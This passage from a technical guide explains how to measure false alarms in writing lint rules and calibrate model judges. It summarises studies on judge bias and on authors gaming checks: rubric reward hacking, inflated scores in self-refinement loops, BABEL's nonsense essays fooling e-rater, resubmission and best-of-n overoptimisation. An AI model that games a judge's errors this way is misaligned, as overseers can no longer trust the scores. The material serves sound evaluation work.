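Comparison with human text can also show that a rule targets a trait more typical of people than of AI. One example is a rule that flags texts with little variety in their words. Roongta and colleagues tested the common claim that AI writing has a poor vocabulary and found that all 18 models used more varied words than people did in all four genres. Some of the gap may come from differences in text length, but it remained in email, where lengths were similar.

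A rule looks better than it is when tested on the texts used to write or tune it. Kato's main example is a 145-word product announcement with 11 alerts, but five come from patterns added after a model had pointed out those passages. Tramel tuned Slop Guard on seven pre-2020 essays by well-known technical writers, aiming for scores above 80 out of 100, and on one AI-assisted blog post, aiming for about 50. Better evidence comes from Tramel's later run on 9,000 old American newspaper texts, which most often scored between 80 and 100.

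### What SlopBench found

SlopBench, published in September 2026, measures how much stiff, repetitive writing, often called "slop", 18 models produce. The models wrote emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat messages for 112 tasks, giving 19,928 outputs. The researchers work at Slashy, which sells an AI-assisted email program and chooses among such models for that program. They published the prompts, outputs and scoring code.

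Each model gets a score from 0 to 100 on four measures: how far its texts exceed the requested length, how often it repeats an opener, how even its paragraph lengths are, and how often it uses certain fixed constructions. A few extreme texts can distort these scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst score for length, 19.2, even though its typical text was well under the limit. Most of that score came from three replies of more than 2,000 words to a prompt that asked for 25 to 70. Capping each text's contribution would have lowered the score to 8.3.

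The fourth measure covers 16 constructions in four genres, or 64 combinations. A combination scores 0 if models use the construction no more often than people do, and 100 if they use it at least three times as often. The median scores were as follows.

| Score | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 |
| 100 | 15 |
| Strictly between 0 and 100 on the scale | 1 |
| Fixed score of 50, because only models used it | 3 |
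| No score, because neither people nor models used it | 12 |

The measure therefore worked almost like a yes-or-no test, despite its sliding scale. "Delve" and "tapestry", two of the best-known signs of AI writing, scored 0 wherever they had a score. Only "not X but Y" in essays scored between the two extremes. In the other three genres, the typical model used that contrast no more than people did. Before banning it as a sign of AI writing, a team should count how often its own author uses it.

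The overall ranking is weaker evidence than the separate measures because it depends on weights the researchers chose. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest total, 21.1, which was the best score, and Mistral Large had the highest, 40.6. The researchers also tried 500 random sets of weights, and none reproduced the original order of all 18 models. Mistral Large stayed worst in 97% of the sets, but Kimi stayed best in only 58%.

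They also asked visitors to a website to pick the sloppier of two texts. The visitors' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 with the scores (95% interval −0.55 to 0.37). A high rating meant cleaner writing, so a strong link would have given a clearly negative correlation. But the ratings were too noisy to show whether there was a link. When the researchers simulated votes on 18 equally sloppy models, 15 of the 18 real ratings fell within the range that covered 90% of the simulated ones.

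### Human writing that breaks the rules

Two of the seven essays Tramel tested scored below 80. An essay by the computer scientist Peter Norvig scored 63 because it had three contrasts of the form "X, not Y". A 1986 lecture by the mathematician Richard Hamming scored 39, well below the 60 at which Tramel advises rewriting a text. Tramel attributes this to its length of over 14,000 words and its spoken style, which includes five uses of "on the other hand".

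The scoring formula probably made this worse. Slop Guard adds up penalty points per 1,000 words, but for some patterns each repeat adds more points than the last. The second contrast counts 3.5 times as much as the first, and the third 6 times as much. A 6,000-word text with six contrasts therefore gets about seven times the penalty rate of a 1,000-word text with one, even though both use contrasts equally often.

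People also disagree about what slop is. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, a study by Shaib and colleagues that Roongta and colleagues cite, annotators labelled texts as slop or not. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from −0.15 to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 on another statistic, which is more reliable when one label is much more common. Because readers apply the slop label so differently, a team can measure false alarms only against a narrower requirement, such as "no phrase from this list".

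Pacer and Suchow avoided some of these disputes by requiring every Proselint rule to cite a recognised expert on usage. They left out rules over which experts had unresolved disagreements. They also scored linters by T(1 − α)ᵏ, where T is the number of correct flags, α is the share of flags that are wrong, and k sets how heavily wrong flags count. With k = 2, a linter with 100 correct flags and 10 wrong ones scores 83, while one with 150 of each scores 38.

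A large share of a rule's flags can be wrong even when it rarely flags good text. Suppose a rule catches every real fault and wrongly flags 1.5% of good drafts. If 20 of 1,000 drafts have the fault, the rule flags about 35 drafts, and 15 of those flags (about 42%) are wrong. If the author then learns to avoid the fault and only 2 in 1,000 drafts have it, the same rule flags about 17 drafts, and nearly 90% of those flags are wrong.

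### How Google kept developers listening

Software engineers learned early that people stop reading a tool's warnings when too many are unhelpful. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a program that looks for bugs in Java code. During one company-wide week in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings and fixed only 640. Many of the others pointed to real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

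Google now counts any warning that a developer doesn't act on as an "effective false positive", even if the warning is correct. Checks that run during code review must keep these below 10%, and checks that stop code from compiling must produce none. Developers can click "Not useful" on any warning. If a check gets too many of these clicks, Google switches it off until its owner improves it. The overall rate of effective false positives is just below 5%, according to Google's engineering book.

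Developers sometimes report a correct warning as a false alarm because its message is unclear. One check drew weekly complaints that it had miscounted, although it was right every time. Developers were using a formatting code that the function did not accept, and the complaints stopped once the message included this explanation. Google also removed settings that let each developer hide warnings. Developers then complained about annoying results, and when Google asked them why, it found defects in the linters that the settings had hidden. For example, one C++ linter had been running on files in a different language.

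These methods depend on people ignoring bad warnings. A language model that has to clear every warning will usually change the text whether the warning is right or wrong, so almost none of the warnings would count as false positives under Google's definition. A team using a model this way needs a person to read a sample of the flagged passages and decide whether each one needed changing.

### Keeping the rules auditable

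A team should store the version of Vale, the rules and the settings with each result so that it can explain the verdict later. Vale's *instructions for coding agents* give a command option that ignores settings on the user's own machine, so that the same repository gets the same verdicts on other machines. A team can adapt someone else's rule by writing a new one that extends it. If the new rule removes a phrase that the original no longer contains, Vale reports an error, so the team finds out that the original has changed.

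Exceptions also need a recorded reason. Vale offers ready-made instructions for AI assistants, which include writing the reason for a setting next to it in the configuration. For the help pages, an entry might read "Allowed in quoted error messages; confirmed by the documentation editor, 3 November". When the error message changes, the next editor can see that the exception is no longer needed.

GitLab requires writers to fix every existing violation before a rule can become an error. If there are too many to fix at once, the rule starts as a warning, which also lets the team see what it catches before it blocks anyone's work.

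Every rule should have at least one test text that it must flag and one that it must leave alone. Without the first, a mistyped pattern that matches nothing looks the same as a rule that nobody has broken. The *Voices* package tests its rules on a faulty draft and on clean rewrites that must produce no alerts. Those rewrites guard against accidental changes, but they are weak evidence about false alarms on other writing, because they are there to show text that passes. A better set of good texts would include pages that people wrote and nobody edited to fit the rules, along with known hard cases such as "no fever, no cough". Whenever an editor confirms a false alarm, the passage should be added to the set.

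The team should estimate the false-alarm rate from a random sample of good texts that it has not used for tuning, without adding the hard cases. If a rule flags none of 100 such texts, the team can be 95% confident only that the rule's false-alarm rate is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 texts with no false alarms.

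## Writing model-graded checks and calibrating them against people

A model-graded check needs the same measurement as a lint rule, but its wording has to be clear first. If two editors would read a requirement differently, nobody can say how often the model grades it wrongly.

### Turning a requirement into a yes-or-no question

Onibokun's *Automate Content Quality with VectorLint GitHub Action* gives a sample rule for VectorLint, a tool that has a language model review documents. The rule scores a text from 1 to 4 for "Language Authenticity". The judge has to count three things together: 30 listed buzzwords, overly formal phrases and overused verbs. One or two violations score 3, and five or more score 1. A writer who gets a 2 can't tell from the score which of the three went wrong. The rule counts a buzzword even where it is appropriate, so code could count the buzzwords exactly. The judge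 could then decide separately whether a phrase is too formal for its context. The rule also asks the judge to quote every violation, which is worth keeping.

Requirement 7 in the backup company's style sheet, "The engineer's notes support every claim", has similar problems. "Every claim" covers many kinds of statement, and "support" could mean anything from stating the claim to being about the same subject.

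*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how wording like this fails. It classifies 53,447 training-run verdicts in which a judge accepted a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36% the text met only part of a compound criterion. In 35% the judge gave credit for something the text never stated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the right claim. The judge's instructions already told it to answer "false" if any part of a criterion was missing, so a general warning is not enough.

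The company can rewrite requirement 7 in three steps.

The first step is to split it. Editors list the kinds of claim that could hurt a reader and write a criterion for each:

- 7a. The notes mention every menu, button and option that the page names.
- 7b. The notes state every effect on the reader's files that the page describes.
- 7c. The notes give every number and time limit on the page.

Next, the criterion has to define what counts as evidence. Suppose the page includes the claim "Restoring a file keeps its sharing settings", but the only related fact in the notes is that the program writes a copy to the original folder. A judge might accept the claim because both sentences are about restoring files, or because many backup programs do keep sharing settings. The criterion has to rule out both as evidence.

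Finally, the criterion asks for quotations. Criterion 7b then reads:

```
Find each sentence on the page that says what happens to the
reader's files. Copy it word for word. Under it, copy the passage
in the engineer's notes that states the same effect, or write
"none". A passage on the same subject is not enough, and neither
is general knowledge about backup programs.
Answer "no" if any sentence has "none" under it. Otherwise answer
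"yes". If the page has no such sentences, answer "yes".
```

The quotations let an editor check a verdict in seconds. Code can also search the notes for each quoted passage and reject the verdict if the passage isn't there. That catches invented evidence, although a real quotation can still be irrelevant.

The last line of the criterion settles a case that judges would otherwise have to guess at. Judges may also have to guess whether a text must include every example in a list. Under the prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used, a text doesn't have to include all the examples that a criterion lists after "such as". If a criterion does require every item, it should say so or be split into several criteria.

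It also helps if the person who wrote the requirement writes the criteria. He et al. did this for their benchmark, where experts split each set of instructions into up to 20 separately checkable criteria. Before any judge uses the new wording, two editors should apply it to the same 20 or so pages. If they disagree, the wording needs more work.

### Choosing how to put the question

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) surveys how researchers prompt model judges. It describes a common default for open-ended tasks, which is to give the judge one criterion per call and have it write a critique before answering true or false.

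**Explanation before the verdict.** *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared prompts for five judges that picked the better of two answers. Requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points. Combining that analysis with a set of criteria and running each comparison in both orders raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

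Grading each criterion in a separate call costs less than the number of calls suggests, because the judge writes a verdict on every criterion either way and providers often charge less for the part of a prompt that repeats from call to call. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Luna cost $1.84 with one call per criterion and $1.01 with the whole rubric in each call, a ratio of 1.82. The ratio for DeepSeek was 1.56. Without the discount for repeated text, the ratios would have been 2.36 for Luna and 1.83 for DeepSeek. The ratios tend to rise with longer rubrics.

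Grading each criterion in a separate call may have little effect on accuracy. When Mahmoud and colleagues switched to it from grading all the criteria together, agreement with medical experts changed by less than 1.5 points. LintMe flagged far more problems with separate calls, but nobody knows how many of those flags were right. For the backup page, it makes sense to grade 7a, 7b and 7c in separate calls, because a failure there can block a page. The minor style criteria can share one call.

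A model-graded check can give a yes-or-no answer or a score on a scale. A scale suits qualities that come in degrees, such as how friendly a page sounds, but the team has to decide which score is good enough, and editors have to agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4. A yes-or-no answer gives two error rates that are easy to measure. It is less useful for ranking drafts, though even a five-point scale often gives them the same score. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges choosing among ten responses produced ties much more often when they rated each response from 1 to 5 than when they compared responses in pairs.

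A model judge can rate one text at a time or compare two. Rating ten drafts takes ten calls, while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A comparison can find the better of two drafts but can't show whether either is fit to publish, so a check on a single page needs to rate that page on its own.

Judges tend to favour text from their own model, and sometimes from other models by the same developer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on criteria that code could check. For criteria a text had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own text with how often it wrongly passed text from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no favouritism.

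On programming problems, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5's mistakes might be harder to spot, so the researchers also compared programs of similar difficulty. Its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so the favouritism affected few of them. On IFEval, whose formatting and wording constraints are closer to a style sheet, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

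Favouritism can still have a meaningful effect on a total score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after allowing for its general leniency. Favouritism was stronger on criteria that describe a fault, where "yes" is bad, than on criteria that describe a merit. It was much worse when judges compared pairs than when they checked criteria. It was also slightly worse with one criterion per call than with all of them together, which is a small argument against separate calls.

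The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the author. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Leaving out criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced it. A team can therefore run two judges on a sample of pages and use their disagreements to find criteria that need rewriting.

### Length, layout and position

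Soumik also wrote pairs of answers that should have tied. In one set, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added nothing of value. In another, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown headings, lists and similar formatting. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer or formatted answer minus the share in which it picked the other, so zero means no preference.

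| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Two people who rated 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Formatting might make an answer easier to read, which would justify some preference for it, but that may not explain why these judges chose it so much more often than people did.

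The length results seem to contradict Norman and colleagues, who found almost no link between length and verdict in any of these five judges. The findings probably differ because Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, where longer ones often have more content or more mistakes, while Soumik's pairs isolated length.

The two studies also differ on position bias. Soumik found a preference of at most 0.04 for the answer shown first, but gave the judges two identical answers and allowed a tie, which makes the test easy to pass. Norman and colleagues' figures, on a different scale, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. When the two answers differ, position matters more if the choice is hard. Swapping the order changed 9% of a typical judge's verdicts on a benchmark of everyday questions and 17% on a harder one.

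Answer order can't bias a check that grades a single page, but length and formatting could. The backup company can test the effect of formatting by removing it from 50 pages and running criterion 7b again. The claims stay the same, so any change in the verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs is bias.

### How often judges differ from a stronger panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured seven candidate judges before using any of them in training. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, each with its own list of criteria. The researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

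| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False passes, medical | False passes, science | False alarms, medical | False alarms, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
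| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Every judge made more false passes than false alarms, and the weakest judge's errors were nearly all false passes.

The paper calls the error figures rates, but the three numbers for each subject add up to about 100%, so they are shares of all judgements. The chance that an unmet criterion passes also depends on how many criteria the answers failed. If the answers failed 70% of the medical criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed 37.1 of every 70 unmet criteria, or 53%. If they failed 40%, it wrongly passed 93% of the unmet criteria. Using 37.1% as the false-pass rate would make the judge look better than it is in both cases.

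The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel with scores of 80.2 and 80.1, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel members agreed with one another 95% to 97% of the time, so they may be making some of the same mistakes. A team can use a table like this to shortlist judges, but it has to measure error rates on its own pages and criteria.

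### Measuring a judge and correcting its pass rate

The company draws 200 of the author's drafts at random, and editors label each one for criterion 7b without seeing the judge's verdict. They label 120 drafts good and 80 bad. The judge then grades the same drafts.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 good pages | 114 | 6 | 95% | 90% to 98% |
| 80 bad pages | 16 | 64 | 20% | 13% to 30% |

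The judge agrees with the editors on 178 of the 200 pages, or 89%. That figure alone can mislead, because if 90% of pages were good, a judge that passed everything would reach 90% agreement without catching any faults. Norman and colleagues recommend a measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. On the everyday benchmark, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. For a yes-or-no check, the two pass rates are even more useful because they show which kind of error the judge makes.

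The next month, the author writes 2,000 new pages and the judge passes 65% of them. Let θ be the true share of good pages. The judge passes 95% of the good pages and 20% of the rest, so

0.65 = 0.95θ + 0.20(1 − θ)

which gives θ = (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60. The true figure is 60%. In general,

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

where p is the observed pass rate, s is the pass rate of good pages and f is the pass rate of bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this formula from a 1978 method for correcting medical screening tests. If p is below f or above s, the answer falls outside 0 to 100%, which can be a sign that the error rates have changed.

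The corrected figure is uncertain because s and f come from a limited number of labels. Its approximate variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/b + θ² s(1 − s)/g] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of new pages, and b and g are the numbers of bad and good pages in the labelled sample. Here n = 2,000, b = 80 and g = 120, and the 95% interval runs from 54% to 66%. Lee and colleagues add a small-sample adjustment that makes it 53% to 66%. Without any correction, the team would have reported 65% with an interval of 63% to 67%, which misses the true value. Judging 20,000 pages instead of 2,000 would barely narrow the corrected interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

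Editors could also label 200 of the new pages and ignore the judge, which would give an interval of 53% to 67%, almost as narrow. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge equally accurate on good and bad texts has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat using the same number of labels this way. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. The correction saves work mainly when a team reuses one set of labels for many batches.

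Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the labels between bad and good pages in a ratio of about (1/p − 1) × √(f/(1 − s)). In this example the ratio is 1.08, so an even split would be close to ideal. If the team needs more bad pages, it should not pick them from pages the judge has rejected, because that would make the false-pass rate look lower than it is. If the editors reword the criterion after studying the judge's mistakes on these 200 pages, they need fresh pages to measure the new version.

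The correction applies to the batch as a whole and doesn't change individual verdicts. About 12% of the pages that pass are still bad (0.20 × 0.40 / 0.65). If a page has to pass ten checks, a false-alarm rate of 5% is ten times what the style sheet can allow, so criterion 7b should send failed pages to an editor until its wording improves.

### When the author changes

Reusing the labels assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new pages as on the old ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of applying the same correction to two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged their responses. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts and 33 points less accurate after the shared correction,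 with an interval that excluded zero.

The gap between the two pass rates, s − f, explains the failure. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The formula divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any error. Another method, which used separate labels for each author, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting s, f and the gap for each author, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the gap is small or differs between authors.

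A new version of the same author can cause the same problem. Suppose the company changes the author's prompt, and its unsupported claims become more convincing. The share of good pages stays at 60%, but the judge now passes 40% of the bad ones. The observed pass rate rises from 65% to 73%, and the old correction gives an estimate of 71% good pages, 11 points above the true share. Editors therefore need to label some new drafts whenever the author's model or prompt changes.

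### Variation between runs and pinned versions

A judge can give different verdicts on the same page even at temperature zero. Measured pass rates already average over this variation, but it can change the result for an individual page. If a borderline page has a 70% chance of passing on each call, the majority of three independent calls passes it 78% of the time. Repeating the call makes the verdict steadier, but a judge that misreads the criterion will usually do so on all three calls. Norman and colleagues suggest at least three runs to measure stability, with response caching turned off because a cache would return the first answer again. They also found that judges were less consistent on the harder benchmark, so a test on easy pages will make a judge look steadier than it is.

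Changes to the judge are harder to notice. Onibokun's sample settings include a dated version for one model, `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`, but list others only as `gpt-4o` and `gemini-2.5-pro`. A provider can point an undated name at a new version, which changes the error rates even though the team's files stay the same. Rewording the prompt can also change them. The team should pin the dated model version, prompt, criteria and temperature, and store them with each verdict.

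Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, so pinning isn't a complete safeguard. A weekly run on a fixed set of labelled pages can reveal such a change. The editors' labels remain valid when the judge changes, so measuring a replacement only requires running it on the same pages.

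## Working out how hard the author is optimising

The editors' labels give error rates for drafts like the ones they labelled. How long those rates stay accurate depends on how strongly the checks steer the author's later drafts. A team can usually work out how strong that influence is from its prompts, logs and training records. The table lists the ways checks can steer the author, roughly from weakest to strongest, with an indirect one at the end.

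| How the checks affect the author | What the author learns about them | Signs that this applies |
|---|---|---|
| They don't. | Nothing, though earlier training may have taught it what similar checks reward. | Its prompt, files and training data contain no rules, verdicts or scores. |
| The rules are in its prompt. | The wording of each rule, but not how the judge applies it. | The full prompt includes the style sheet, perhaps loaded automatically from a project file. |
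| It revises after each alert. | Which passages failed, and which changes made the alert go away. | The logs show several versions of a page with alerts in between. |
| The system picks one of n drafts by score. | Nothing. The selection does all the work. | The author writes more drafts than anyone reads. |
| It trains on the score. | Whatever raises the score, including habits that no rule mentions. | The score is the reward in RL, or it decides which drafts go into the training data. |
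| People choose its prompt or model by score. | Nothing directly, but the winning prompt or model keeps whatever raised the score. | The stated reason for a change of prompt or model is a higher pass rate. |

Several of these often apply at once. The backup company might put its style sheet in the prompt, allow two rounds of revision, pick the best of four drafts, and use whichever of five prompts had the highest pass rate last month.

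This order is rough because the amount of optimisation also matters. Picking from a thousand drafts can put more pressure on the checks than a short training run. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also shows that how far an author has moved from its starting point doesn't determine how badly it games a score. The author may have moved a long way in a direction where the checks are accurate, or changed only slightly but enough to use a nearby loophole often.

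### When the author knows the rules

Human test-takers faced automatic checks on their prose long before language models did. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has a program called e-rater that scores essays from 1 to 6. It combines measurements that tend to go with good writing, such as long and rare words as a proxy for good vocabulary, and the number and length of paragraphs as a proxy for organisation and development.

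ETS's e-rater worked well on ordinary essays. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (2014) describes a study of about 1,700 prospective students in which e-rater came within one point of a human rater 93% of the time. Two human raters came within one point of each other 99% of the time.

E-rater worked less well on essays written to fool it. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) examined how the program could go wrong if it were the only scorer in an important test. Some essays got higher scores than they deserved, and repetition was one way to get such a score. In a 2014 summary under the same title, Powers and colleagues report that later versions flag such repetition and send the essay to human raters.

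A later attack used meaningless text. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three students built in 2014, largely from a published account of what e-rater measures. They built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. BABEL takes one to three keywords and writes sentences such as "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman submitted 38 of its essays through ETS's practice website, and 16 got the top score. Fourteen of those were between 950 and 999 words long, because Perelman had lengthened them by combining paragraphs from two generated essays.

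In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) responded with a flag for essays generated by BABEL. Perelman objects that no student could run BABEL in an exam room, and that the flag would almost certainly miss a student who pads an essay and memorises rare words. The newer e-rater still gave BABEL's nonsense essays 3s and 4s on the GRE tasks.

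E-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be the cause, since they have students memorise long, well-written passages that people recognise as off topic and e-rater does not. ETS therefore used e-rater on the GRE only to check a human score. If the two disagreed, a second person read the essay, and e-rater's score never counted towards the result.

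A language model with the style sheet in its prompt is like a coached student. It knows what the checks look for, but it gets no feedback on which bad pages pass. It can also still break a rule it knows, as Claude's first attempt at Basic English showed.

### Revising until the alerts stop

An author who can resubmit a page can exploit variation between the judge's runs. Suppose a bad page has a 10% chance of passing each time the judge reads it, and the verdicts are independent. If the author submits the same page 22 times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, even if the author learns nothing from the rejections. A lint rule that rejects the page the first time would reject it every time.

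Taking the majority of three calls for each verdict lowers the chance of a pass from 10% to 2.8%, but an author who tries 22 times would still get at least one pass 46% of the time. It works better to store the first verdict and return it whenever the same text is resubmitted, though the author could get a new verdict by changing a comma. Limiting the number of submissions avoids that problem. The log should record how many times each page went to the judge, because a pass on the ninth try is weaker evidence of quality than a pass on the first.

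In practice the author also changes the page between tries, using the judge's comments. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model judged each essay, scoring it from 1 to 10 on a rubric and suggesting improvements. Another copy rewrote the essay, and they repeated this five times. Three people then scored each version using the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

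With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revised essays much higher than people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's scores stayed high. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but the human scores for its later versions were rising.

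Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. So the inflation came largely from what the judge had seen during the revisions, not just from using a model as the judge. The inflation was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when they shared three rounds than when they shared one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, it was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each condition, it may still have been present. A team can easily avoid much of the risk by having the judge read each revision in a new conversation that contains only the page, the source notes and the criterion.

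Newer models can stop making changes after a few rounds of revision. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 research abstracts ten times each. At temperature zero, every abstract reached a version that the model left unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts and chose the last version every time. But no person rated the results, and GPT-5.5 received no scores or comments, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the author tries to satisfy a judge.

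The loop in *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge and stops as soon as the judge prefers the previous draft to the new one, which took 3.4 rounds on average in one comparison. In an example without this stopping rule, the answer grew longer with each revision. GPT-4 preferred the loop's final answer to the best of ten separate answers 98.4% of the time. Because GPT-4 is also a model judge, some of that margin could come from preferences it shares with the judge in the loop. This could happen even with unrelated models, since *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that errors from optimising against judges with no correct answer to compare with carried over to other model families.

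### Picking one of many drafts

Drafts can be selected by score without giving the author any feedback. Suppose the engineer's notes for one help page leave out an essential fact, so every draft of the page is bad, but each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the author writes 20 independent drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Drafts from one model are rarely independent. If the judge's mistake depends on something all 20 drafts share, such as the same plausible guess about the missing fact, they pass or fail together, and the chance that the judge wrongly passes at least one stays near 5%.

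The harm is greatest on pages the author rarely gets right. On an easier page, where 60% of drafts are good and the judge passes 95% of those, only about 3% of the drafts that pass are bad. Choosing at random among the passing drafts keeps the risk at about 3%, however many drafts the author writes. A team can therefore look at how many drafts each page needed. If the first 19 drafts failed and the twentieth passed, a person should read that draft.

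Choosing the draft with the highest numerical score is riskier than choosing any draft that passes, because the top score may go to the draft that the checks overrate most. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this in 2022, using GPT-3 models. The researchers fitted a formula to the gold score, which stood in for human ratings, under each method of optimisation:

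Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the author's outputs have moved. The constant α sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly exploiting the proxy's errors cancels the gain. Both constants depend on the proxy model, and optimising against larger proxies generally gave better gold scores.

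For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.0 for 20 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows slowly, so a team has to write many more drafts to optimise much harder. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at 20 drafts, the gain would be gone at about 9,700.

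Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found that a larger author model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. Proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and above that more data helped.

The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. This doesn't make RL safer, because RL moved the author much further than best-of-n did for the same change in score. KL divergence therefore can't be used to compare the two methods. When they are compared by proxy score, RL reached a slightly higher peak. Penalising KL divergence worked like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at a given distance.

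*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score.

The exact curves are unlikely to carry over to a stack of lint rules and written criteria. Wahi points out that an imperfect score doesn't have to produce a peak and a decline. If a judge gave every draft one point too many, the ranking would still be correct, and selecting the top draft would do no harm. To plot its own gold curve, a company needs people to rate drafts at several levels of optimisation pressure. It has reason to collect those ratings before increasing n or training for longer, because in the 2022 result the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

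### Training on the score

In the calibration example, a new prompt made the author's bad pages more convincing. Training on the judge's verdicts can do the same. Suppose 60% of the help pages are still good and the judge still passes 95% of those, but training has raised the share of bad pages that it passes from 20% to 60%. The observed pass rate is now

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.81

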